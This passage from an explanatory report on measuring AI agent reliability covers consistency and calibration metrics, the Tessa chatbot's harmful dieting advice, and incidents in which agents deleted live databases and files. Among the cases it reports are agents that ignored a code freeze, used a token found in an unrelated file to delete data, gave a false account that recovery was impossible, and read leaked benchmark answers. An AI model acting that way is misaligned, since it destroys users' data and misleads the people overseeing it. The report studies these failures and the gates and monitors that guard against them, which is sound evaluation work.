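and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose a passenger's refund request succeeds in three runs out of five. Then p̂ is 0.6, and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. Four successes give 0.36. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the measure concerns agreement between runs and not whether the agent was right.

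Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore have very different scores. For example, one agent might always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has a 60% chance of success on every task, independently in each run.

| | Always succeeds on 60% of tasks | Succeeds 60% of the time on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) | 60% | 99% |
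| pass^5 (five successes in five runs) | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency over very many runs | 1 | 0.04 |

The first agent would be much easier for an airline to use, because staff could find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to clerks. They couldn't do this with the second agent, which might refuse one passenger and pay another with exactly the same case. The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows how far an agent is from doing reliably what it can do sometimes. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for these results, describes the gap as substantial for every model.

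An airline can estimate pass^k for small k without running separate groups of tests. Five runs of one task form ten different pairs. If four runs succeeded, both runs succeeded in six of the ten pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%. The airline then averages the estimates across tasks.

With only five runs, agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task will sometimes succeed four or five times in a row by luck. Its expected consistency score is 0.23 with five runs, but would be 0.04 over very many runs.

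The first version of the measure had a worse problem, because it gave an agent that succeeded in four of five runs the same score as one that succeeded in three. The formula in Princeton HAL's *Methodology* divided one version of the variance by another that was smaller by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, and subtracted the result from 1. With five runs, any mixture of successes and failures gave 1 − 5/4, or −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Four readers reported the mistake, and the published paper uses the corrected formula.

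Agents can also reach the same result in different ways. *Trajectory consistency* compares the actions in different runs, using one measure that ignores their order and another that includes it. Suppose one run looks up the booking, then the refund policy, then issues the refund, and another looks up the policy before the booking. The two runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes, so they score 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, on the second. Agents scored much higher on the first measure than on the second. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

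*Resource consistency* measures how similar repeated runs are in the time and money they use. It is lower on GAIA than on the airline tasks, as expected when agents browse the web, and for most models it falls further on harder tasks.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the tasks. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) repeated tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer, and compared the results for each task under different settings. Reliability depended both on how clearly the task was specified and on how much the agent's approach varied between runs. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, the results can differ from run to run. The researchers recommend letting agents ask for clarification and preferring strategies that stay the same across runs.

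### Changing the conditions slightly

*Robustness* is how well an agent keeps its success rate when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing the success rate under the changed conditions by the normal success rate, and they cap the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The researchers made three changes to the conditions, one at a time.

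For *prompt robustness*, a language model rewrote each task five times the way people type, with abbreviations, small mistakes and unfinished sentences, while keeping the meaning the same. For *environment robustness*, the tools returned their data in a different format, with renamed fields and changes such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" for a departure time. For *fault robustness*, the tools sometimes timed out, returned an error or refused the connection.

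Most models handled the faults and the new formats well. Their responses to rewording varied much more, especially on GAIA, where several lost a good deal of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a bigger obstacle than a casually worded request. They suggest that the airline tasks are less sensitive to rewording because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start the agent on a completely different search.

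The faults were also milder than their frequency suggests. The test software caused a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to its published outline, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries would fail in 10.5% of these cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that reaches the agent. High scores under these conditions are weak evidence that an agent could handle a booking system that is down for an hour.

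### Confidence and harm

If an agent could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong, an airline could send those answers to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues tested this ability by having each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task.

*Calibration* measures whether an agent's confidence ratings match its success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 100 refunds and gets 55 right, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points and scores 0.65. *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The score is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher rating, so random ratings would score 0.5.

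An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the other. If it reports 70% confidence for every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its calibration is perfect, but the airline cannot use the ratings to choose which refunds to check. The *Brier score* combines the two. Rabanser and colleagues square the difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), average the squares across tasks, and subtract that average from 1. The agent that always reports 70% gets 0.79.

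Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But on the airline tasks every model was badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models were somewhat less so. Discrimination has generally improved on those tasks but has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, picking a model's most confident answers was hardly better than picking at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it was modestly better.

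For safety, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the run records and look for broken rules. *Compliance* is the share of tasks with no violation. One violation is changing a booking without checking the caller's identity. Even if that caller is the right person, someone who guessed a booking number could use the same gap. *Harm severity* covers only the tasks with violations. It is 1 minus the average severity weight of the worst violation in each task, so a higher score means milder violations.

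The weights depend on how the judge's ratings are grouped. GPT-4o rates each problem from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example. In the final score, though, ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium and get half the maximum weight. An airline that considers a leak of passengers' addresses a severe failure would have to change this grouping.

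Violations were much less frequent in the newest models, and most were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The test is too small to establish much about severe failures. Even if none occurred in the 130 runs (26 airline tasks, five runs each), the 95% upper bound on their rate would be about 2.3% by the rule of three. That bound assumes independent runs, and these repeat only 26 requests, so the evidence is weaker than the bound suggests.

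### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and the Brier score into an overall reliability score that excludes safety. They found that this score rose much more slowly than accuracy between 2024 and 2026, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but, according to Princeton HAL, no more reliable on GAIA.

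Accuracy and reliability are only loosely connected in the tracker's scores. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most others, because it fails so regularly. The most accurate agent scores only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence barely indicates which answers are wrong.

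The range of overall scores is narrow partly because robustness makes up a third of the score, and even the least robust agent gets 0.84 on that measure. Robustness had little room to rise, so the overall score would have grown slowly even if consistency had improved a great deal. Outcome consistency is therefore more informative than the overall score. It ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across agents, and newer models do not reliably do better on both tests.

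Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. One explanation is that a larger model can find more ways to solve a problem, so its runs differ more. Models that wrote out their reasoning before acting were generally more reliable than those that didn't, but the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy.

The tracker's late-November 2026 version still lists the same 15 agents as the paper and omits models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Columbia DAPLab tested on tax returns. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore covers only models up to May 2026, and a new test is needed to show whether it holds for current ones.

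Some of the earlier results were also wrong because of faults in the tests and the software that ran them. When Princeton HAL's researchers examined their GAIA software, they found that agents could read the right answers in a file stored next to the task. In many runs, agents had gone straight to websites that publish the answers. Other faults made the agents look worse. For example, every task with a particular type of spreadsheet file failed because a piece of software was missing. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. Removing the faulty airline tasks also improved predictability scores, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

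Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their two tests cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each test with only one harness, the software around the model, and a different harness might give different results. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. They set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

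### Whether better models make these measures redundant

A sceptic can object that reliability needs no separate measures, because reliability scores will improve if accuracy keeps rising. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with 100% accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently, like the two in the earlier example that each succeeded 60% of the time. High accuracy on a fixed set of tasks also does not guarantee that an agent will still succeed when those tasks are reworded.

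If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. At 80% accuracy, the highest on the tracker, the minimum is only 0.36, so measuring consistency adds a lot of information. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so the objection becomes stronger as agents approach perfect accuracy on a given kind of task.

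The predictability score also partly supports the objection. An agent that reports its average success rate as its confidence on every task does not distinguish the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, yet its Brier score is 1 − a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy. That is 0.79 at 70% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. Part of any rise in this score therefore comes from higher accuracy.

Harm still needs its own measure, because neither accuracy nor consistency shows how severe the remaining errors are.

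A second objection is that more reliability, as these scores define it, is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but of little use. An agent that can try different routes may also get past an obstacle that would stop one with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the measures to suit the job or leave some out. For example, an airline could ignore the order in which its refund agent looks things up, but it would still want two passengers with the same ticket and reason to get the same answer.

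## What deployed systems have shown

Researchers choose the tasks in an experiment and may leave out the requests that would cause the worst failures. A deployed system receives those requests too, so its records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. However, the records are seldom complete enough to show how often such failures happen.

### A chatbot that changed after its tests

Tessa was a chatbot that psychologists designed to help prevent eating disorders. It took young women at risk through an introduction and eight conversations on topics such as body image in the media and comparing oneself with others. The original version was essentially a programmed system. Its designers wrote the replies in advance, and software from X2AI (later Cass) chose among them.

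*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven members of the team behind the chatbot Tessa read more than 150,000 lines of its conversations with 2,409 users, which took them at most sixty hours in total. They found that many scripted replies did not fit what users had typed. One prompt asked users to list things they liked about themselves. When a user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa gave its fixed reply, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording and wrote extra replies for negative answers.

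Some changes caused new faults. After the team added a reminder message in January 2020, users had trouble stopping the chatbot from texting them. But the reviewers found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines users typed from 10 March onwards. Chan and colleagues still advised reading conversations regularly after a program is final, because any later change could introduce a problem. The designers also ran a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). According to MDedge, 352 women in the trial used the chatbot and 348 were on a waiting list.

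The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass upgraded its system that year, which gave Tessa a question-and-answer feature in which a generative model wrote new replies.

In spring 2023 the charity NEDA decided to close its telephone helpline after more than twenty years, and promoted the chatbot Tessa as a resource. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon gave her weight-loss tips, including a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

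NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that the vendor, Cass, never told the charity about the generative feature and that the charity would not have agreed to it. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. According to The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot's AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*, the charity believed that the original version was still running. If so, it was relying on tests of a version that had been replaced. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn against assuming that a chatbot's results will hold after a software upgrade.

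Sharp and colleagues also argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it contained an AI component that classified the tone of users' messages. Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. But Sharp and colleagues' example, the reply about great qualities, is poor evidence for their argument. It was a standard scripted reply to that prompt, and classifying the tone of users' answers was part of the repair.

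An earlier complaint suggests that the generative feature may not have caused all of Tessa's harmful advice. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, reported that Tessa had urged her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and snack on foods such as fruit. Rauws said this advice came from scripted text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, someone wrote the harmful advice into the program, which repeated it exactly. Rauws also mentioned an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson said she did not know which event he meant.

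VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) quotes Thompson's defense of the chatbot's record. She wrote that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were "off messaging", which is about 25 replies. The rate per conversation would be higher. If a conversation contains twenty replies and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being off-message, about 2% of conversations contain at least one such reply. A single reply that encourages dieting may be a severe failure for a person with an eating disorder, so frequency alone is a poor measure of the risk.

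The figure may also overstate or understate the problem. Thompson reported a 600% surge in traffic and signs that "bad actors" were trying to trick the chatbot, so ordinary users may have received fewer bad replies than the average suggests. But VentureBeat didn't report how the off-message replies were identified, and a count based on complaints would have missed most of them.

In their last review, the designers found a few minor errors in 26,305 lines, while the charity counted about 25 off-message replies in a similar number of messages. This suggests that the upgraded chatbot was worse, but the comparison is rough. The designers counted lines typed by users, many of whom had come through social media advertising, whereas the charity counted messages from a period when critics were probing the chatbot. The charity may also have used a different standard for errors.

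### Agents that deleted data

Tessa could only send messages, but agents with access to files and databases can do other kinds of damage. Public accounts describe several such cases from 2025 and 2026 in some detail.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing a Replit agent that builds apps from written requests. After nine days of work on a web app for a database of business contacts, he told the agent to change nothing without his approval. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still ran commands that wiped the live database. According to SaaStr, the business Lemkin founded, the lost data included records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

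The agent could delete live data even though its session was for development work. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since Replit was still working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database.

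After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that this was wrong "and the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback function, including its effect on databases. According to TechTarget, Masad explained that the agent lacked the proper internal documents. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

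Accounts of the case differ on basic facts. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor with a summary labelled as AI-generated, records "permanent data loss", but Lemkin's own posts contradict this. The Stack doubts that such a quickly built project counted as a production system, and notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot check how he worded the freeze or what the agent did just before the deletion.

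Nine months later, a similar accident halted business at PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. To fix this, the agent set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

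The agent needed a digital key, called a token, to do this, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions across the whole account. The volume held the live database. Railway's interface carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the backups disappeared from view along with the data.

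On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

A Railway customer eventually got back all the data that an agent had deleted, Abdelwahab writes for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Its website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay there too.

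Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower kinds of token, including one restricted to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest choice the easiest. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", which matches Crane's post, written before the recovery, but not the final outcome.

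Crane emphasizes what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted a rule it had broken, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the agent had deleted the volume with a web request, so the rule did not literally cover the case, but a human engineer would probably have understood its purpose. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it afterwards in reply to a question that presupposed a mistake. The token, the request and Railway's response are much better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab largely agree on those.

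Later in 2026 the same thing happened to a user with no live business system. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The job required changes to page numbers, but the agent could also delete whole files, and nothing stopped it. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

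Cross also describes an incident in September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. The cause was a *directory junction*, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another elsewhere on the disk. A command aimed at files that seem to belong to a copy can therefore reach the originals. An ordinary clean-up script can delete files in the same way.

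Data that an agent deletes may not be recoverable. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season of a television programme. According to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, the broadcaster postponed the premiere, and hundreds of days of work were lost. The agents that deleted Lemkin's contacts and Baude's notes made similar errors, but both men could restore an earlier version.

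Ordinary access restrictions would have prevented at least the Replit and PocketOS deletions, whatever the model produced, so it is hard to say how much the agents are to blame. A badly written script with Crane's token could also have deleted the volume. But a script uses only the tokens its author gave it, while the agent searched for a token and used it in a way nobody at PocketOS had considered. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's interface treated the agent's request exactly like one from an automated script, and was designed on the assumption that whoever sent a request had a reason for it.

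### Incidents without a count of use

A single incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion with "That 1000% shouldn't be possible". Organisations can also use an incident to decide what to check in their own systems. An airline that reads about PocketOS, for example, can immediately search its files for forgotten tokens.

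Estimating how often agents fail requires knowing both the number of failures and the number of runs in which they could have happened. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker being involved, but nobody has published the total number of runs. If those agents had completed ten million runs between them, the rate would be about 19 per million, slightly above the 15 severe failures per million at which the refund agent broke even with the program. If they had completed ten billion, the rate would be about 0.019 per million, far below the break-even rate.

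The count of cases is unreliable too. Cyera sells data protection products to companies, so it has a reason to look for alarming cases, but any collector would miss most of the failures that companies keep to themselves. Silent failures are especially likely to be missing. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but a refund agent that pays slightly too much may run for months before anyone notices, and it won't make the news. Public records therefore probably overstate the share of failures that are sudden and dramatic.

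A growing number of reported incidents is hard to interpret. If reports double in a year while use of agents grows tenfold, reports per run have fallen to a fifth of what they were. Reports can also fall while incidents per run rise, if journalists lose interest in deletions that no longer seem new.

To compare agents with the programs they replace, an organisation would need to know how many times each has run and how many times it has failed. Programs and people also delete databases, but a faulty script seldom makes international news. The airline therefore cannot conclude from a list of agent incidents that its old refund program is safer.

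### A record that counts the miles

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in American cities. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, Fortune reported in November 2026.

Waymo's cars are learned systems, but unlike language-model agents, they use neural networks to interpret sensor data and control a vehicle. They were compared with human drivers, so the results also don't show whether a learned system is safer than an explicitly programmed one. But the comparison counts injuries, which are hard to overlook, and reports them per mile driven. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers it chose as comparable.

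This record is strong evidence about injury crashes in general but much weaker evidence about deaths, which are rarer. By the rule of three, even 270 million miles without a certain kind of crash would show only that its rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate of fatal crashes on American roads.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

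The ban is consistent with the 82% figure. The closure added no injuries to the count, although road workers could easily have been hurt. The figure also averages over all the conditions in which the cars drive, so a serious weakness in one uncommon condition may hardly affect it. Several cars made the same mistake, as expected of vehicles that share software. California could restrict the cars only where the problem had appeared. An airline could similarly restrict a refund agent that kept mishandling group bookings, provided that its records listed those bookings separately.

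### What organisations measure

Few organisations keep records as good as Waymo's for their agents. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 evaluated their agents without a fixed set of test tasks, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. Building a test set is slow when experts have to supply the answers, and two teams needed months to collect and label the data.

People do much of the work of evaluating deployed agents. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% use human reviewers, 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use rule-based checks. With so few answers, the true share using human reviewers could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%, even if the respondents were a random sample. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. Some sent low-confidence answers to experts and also sampled the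 high-confidence ones, which is sensible because agents' confidence predicts their errors poorly.

Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or people who would otherwise do the work, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. One team's agent for personnel questions had replaced a mixture of software and human procedures, so there was no single earlier system to compare it with. Most of these organisations have not tried to answer the airline's question of whether an agent does less harm than the program it replaces.

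The agents in the survey also work under tighter control than those that deleted the databases. Sixteen of the twenty interviewed teams fix the order of the main steps in advance. Just over half of the surveyed systems serve an organisation's own employees, who can catch errors before they reach a customer. One agent that investigates faults in live software is allowed to read the data but not change it, and it writes a report for an engineer. The only team that lets its agent explore freely runs it in an isolated environment and checks the agent's work before releasing that work.

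Agents are widely used even though their developers still rank reliability as the greatest difficulty, partly because the teams limit what an error can do. A good record under such limits therefore cannot justify giving the agent more freedom. If engineers reject every dangerous suggestion, the final results will look safe no matter how often the agent makes one. An airline that wants to remove the clerk who approves refunds should count how many of the agent's proposals the clerk has rejected, as well as how many wrong refunds it issued.

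Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. Agents have since become able to finish much longer tasks, so teams may already have loosened their limits on steps. The researchers expect the underlying practices to outlast the percentages. They relied on what teams told them and did not inspect the systems, but are now working on direct audits. Their sample leaves out people like Baude, who use a general agent on their own files and have no team to restrict it. The survey and the incident reports largely describe different parts of the same market, and neither shows how large each part is.

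Even a careful team may not learn about errors for a long time. When a programming agent's code fails a test, the failure shows up within minutes, but with an agent that handles insurance requests, the first sign of a mistake may be a financial loss or a patient whose approval comes late. Refund errors are easier to find because clerks can check any payment against the policy. For a few months, the airline could send a random share of requests to the old program and the rest to the agent, and have clerks check a random sample from each. It would then have the number of failures and the number of requests checked for each system, drawn from the same pool of passengers. A sample of 3,000 requests per system would measure ordinary errors well but would be far too small to confirm that severe failures are rare.

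## Rule checks, restricted permissions and human approval

Clerks at the refund desk have time to check only a sample of payments against the policy, but a program can check every stored run against some of the policy's rules. Huang (2026) did this in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* with 456 runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, where an agent helps customers whose phones have stopped working. The runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, which had attempted each of 114 tasks four times.

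### What checks on run records find

The benchmark's own scoring looks at how a run ended. Huang added three more checks, one at a time:

| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | A wrong final result | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of 19 rules from the policy | 391 |
| Support checker | Sales and claims of success that the agent's own readings do not support | 401 |
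| Trained monitor | Patterns typical of failed runs | 407 |

In one run, the agent looked up a suspended phone line and received a record showing that the contract had ended. The policy forbids restoring such a line, but the agent restored it after the customer paid an overdue bill, then passed the customer to a human. The benchmark scored this run as a success because the hand-over was the only action it required, and its scoring has no way to forbid an action. The agent restored the line in 30 of the 32 runs where the record showed an ended contract, and at least 22 of those 30 runs counted as successes.

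In another run, the agent broke no written rule. It read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2. It had checked the usage and the price, and the amount was below the permitted maximum. The support checker flagged the sale because it would have been justified only if the customer had run out of data. The benchmark also scored this run as a failure, but a failing score does not show which step went wrong.

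Not all 407 flags indicate a harmful run. Many are for procedural lapses, such as not confirming that a SIM card worked after the customer reinserted it. Four of the rules depend on facts about the fault that the agent could not see. Only the monitor flagged the last six runs, and these flags may be false alarms, since Huang set it to allow alarms on up to a tenth of the runs that the benchmark passed.

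The 49 unflagged runs may still contain failures, because the four checks cover only four kinds of failure. Huang's rules are also one reading of one policy, and no check covers a requirement that nobody wrote down. Even when no run broke a rule, the audit is limited evidence that the agent will follow it. For example, the agent never put two tool calls in one message, but the 456 runs repeat 114 tasks. Huang therefore puts the 95% upper bound on that rule's violation rate at 2.6%, about four times what 456 independent runs would give.

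### A gate at the refund desk

An audit finds a forbidden refund only after the money has gone, whereas a gate checks the call first. Suppose the passenger with the thirty-hour-old ticket writes that she booked only twenty hours ago, and the model responds with a call to the refund tool. The gate then works like this:

1. The harness passes the call, with its booking number, to the gate instead of the refund tool.
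2. The gate reads the booking from the database. It does not use the conversation, so the passenger's account of when she booked has no effect.
3. The gate's code tests the conditions for a refund. The ticket is basic economy, the booking is 30 hours old, the flight is running and the passenger has no insurance, so none of the conditions holds.
4. The gate returns a refusal with the reason, and the refund tool never runs.
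5. The harness adds the refusal to the model's text in place of a tool result. The model then produces its next output, perhaps a reply explaining the deadline.

A rule check in code guarantees that no forbidden call executes, however often the model proposes one. The check is a few lines that a reviewer can read, so the guarantee also covers messages that nobody has tested, and it still holds when the model or prompt changes. When Huang ran the 30 forbidden restorations through such a check, it rejected all of them. These were stored runs, so it is unknown what the agent would have done after being refused.

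The guarantee holds only if every relevant call passes through the gate. If the refund agent also has a general payment tool, it can use that to send the money without the gate checking the call. Similarly, the PocketOS deletion bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay because it went through an older interface.

The data that the gate checks must also be current when the call runs. Suppose a gate refuses to refund the same booking twice, and a passenger has two conversations open at once. If both runs propose the refund at the same moment, the gate may read "not yet refunded" both times, and the airline pays twice. Programmers can prevent this by locking the booking until the payment is complete. However, a gate cannot correct a wrong record, so if the database has the wrong booking time, the gate will apply the 24-hour rule to that time.

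A gate can block an action, but it cannot make the agent take a required one. If the airline owes a passenger a refund and the agent ends the conversation without calling the refund tool, the gate has no call to check. The telecom policy required a diagnostic test after certain repairs, and the agent skipped it in 23 of the 435 runs where the rule applied. The company could write code to run the test automatically, but then a program would handle that step instead of the agent.

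Gates also work only for rules that a program can check against stored data. The airline pays a refund if insurance covers the passenger's reason. The database shows whether a passenger has insurance but not whether, for example, her mother is ill, so the gate can refuse uninsured passengers, but the agent or a clerk has to judge the reason. A gate can't apply unwritten rules. Enforcing every written telecom rule would still have allowed the $2 sale, and a gate that enforces the 24-hour deadline will refuse people with family emergencies, for whom the clerks have always made an exception.

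### What gates changed in an airline test

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that gates, which stop some of an agent's actions for safety, can also help it finish more tasks. The experiment used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where many tools do not check the policy. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times.

In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The airline could not have solved this by retrying failed runs, because it could not have identified these failures from the run record. The agent was also inconsistent. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but in all five runs on only 8.0% of tasks.

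With four gates, the success rate rose to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose to 26.0%. A repeat with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same gain in the success rate. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. On the other 24 tasks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The gates helped because a forbidden cancellation usually ruins the whole task, while a refusal leaves the booking intact and gives the agent the reason. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. A more forceful prompt would probably not have helped in this task, because the agent already had the rule but was relying on false information. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether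 such a prompt would prevent the other violations.

The four gates were far from equally good. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls that each gate blocked with the correct solutions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations must meet the policy | 161 | 161 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage charges must match the allowance | 42 | 2 |
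| The number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. Like any program, a gate can have faults, including a badly written rule that it applies to everyone. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, the success rate fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

An agent may also fail to recover from a correct refusal. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, and it failed all five runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company's programming agent gets out of such loops. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

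Gates did not improve the success rate in the benchmark's online shop, whose tools already check many of their own rules. The rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected requests that the shop's tools would have accepted. An airline that can edit its refund tool may therefore do better to put the rule inside the tool, where it applies to every call.

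With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the gates still blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is less certain, because nobody repeated the test and the true gain could be close to zero. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may propose fewer forbidden calls. Reddy and colleagues developed the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

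If a gate's code crashed, the test software let the call through. This keeps a bug in a gate from stopping legitimate work, but it also means the gate's guarantee no longer holds when its code crashes. For refunds, an airline would probably want a crashed gate to block the call.

### Monitors that predict trouble

Some harm builds up over several steps, each of which would pass a check on its own. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. The paper's monitor tries to estimate the danger before harm occurs.

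The monitor's designers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The monitor's software then counts how often each state follows each of the others across 30 recorded runs. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

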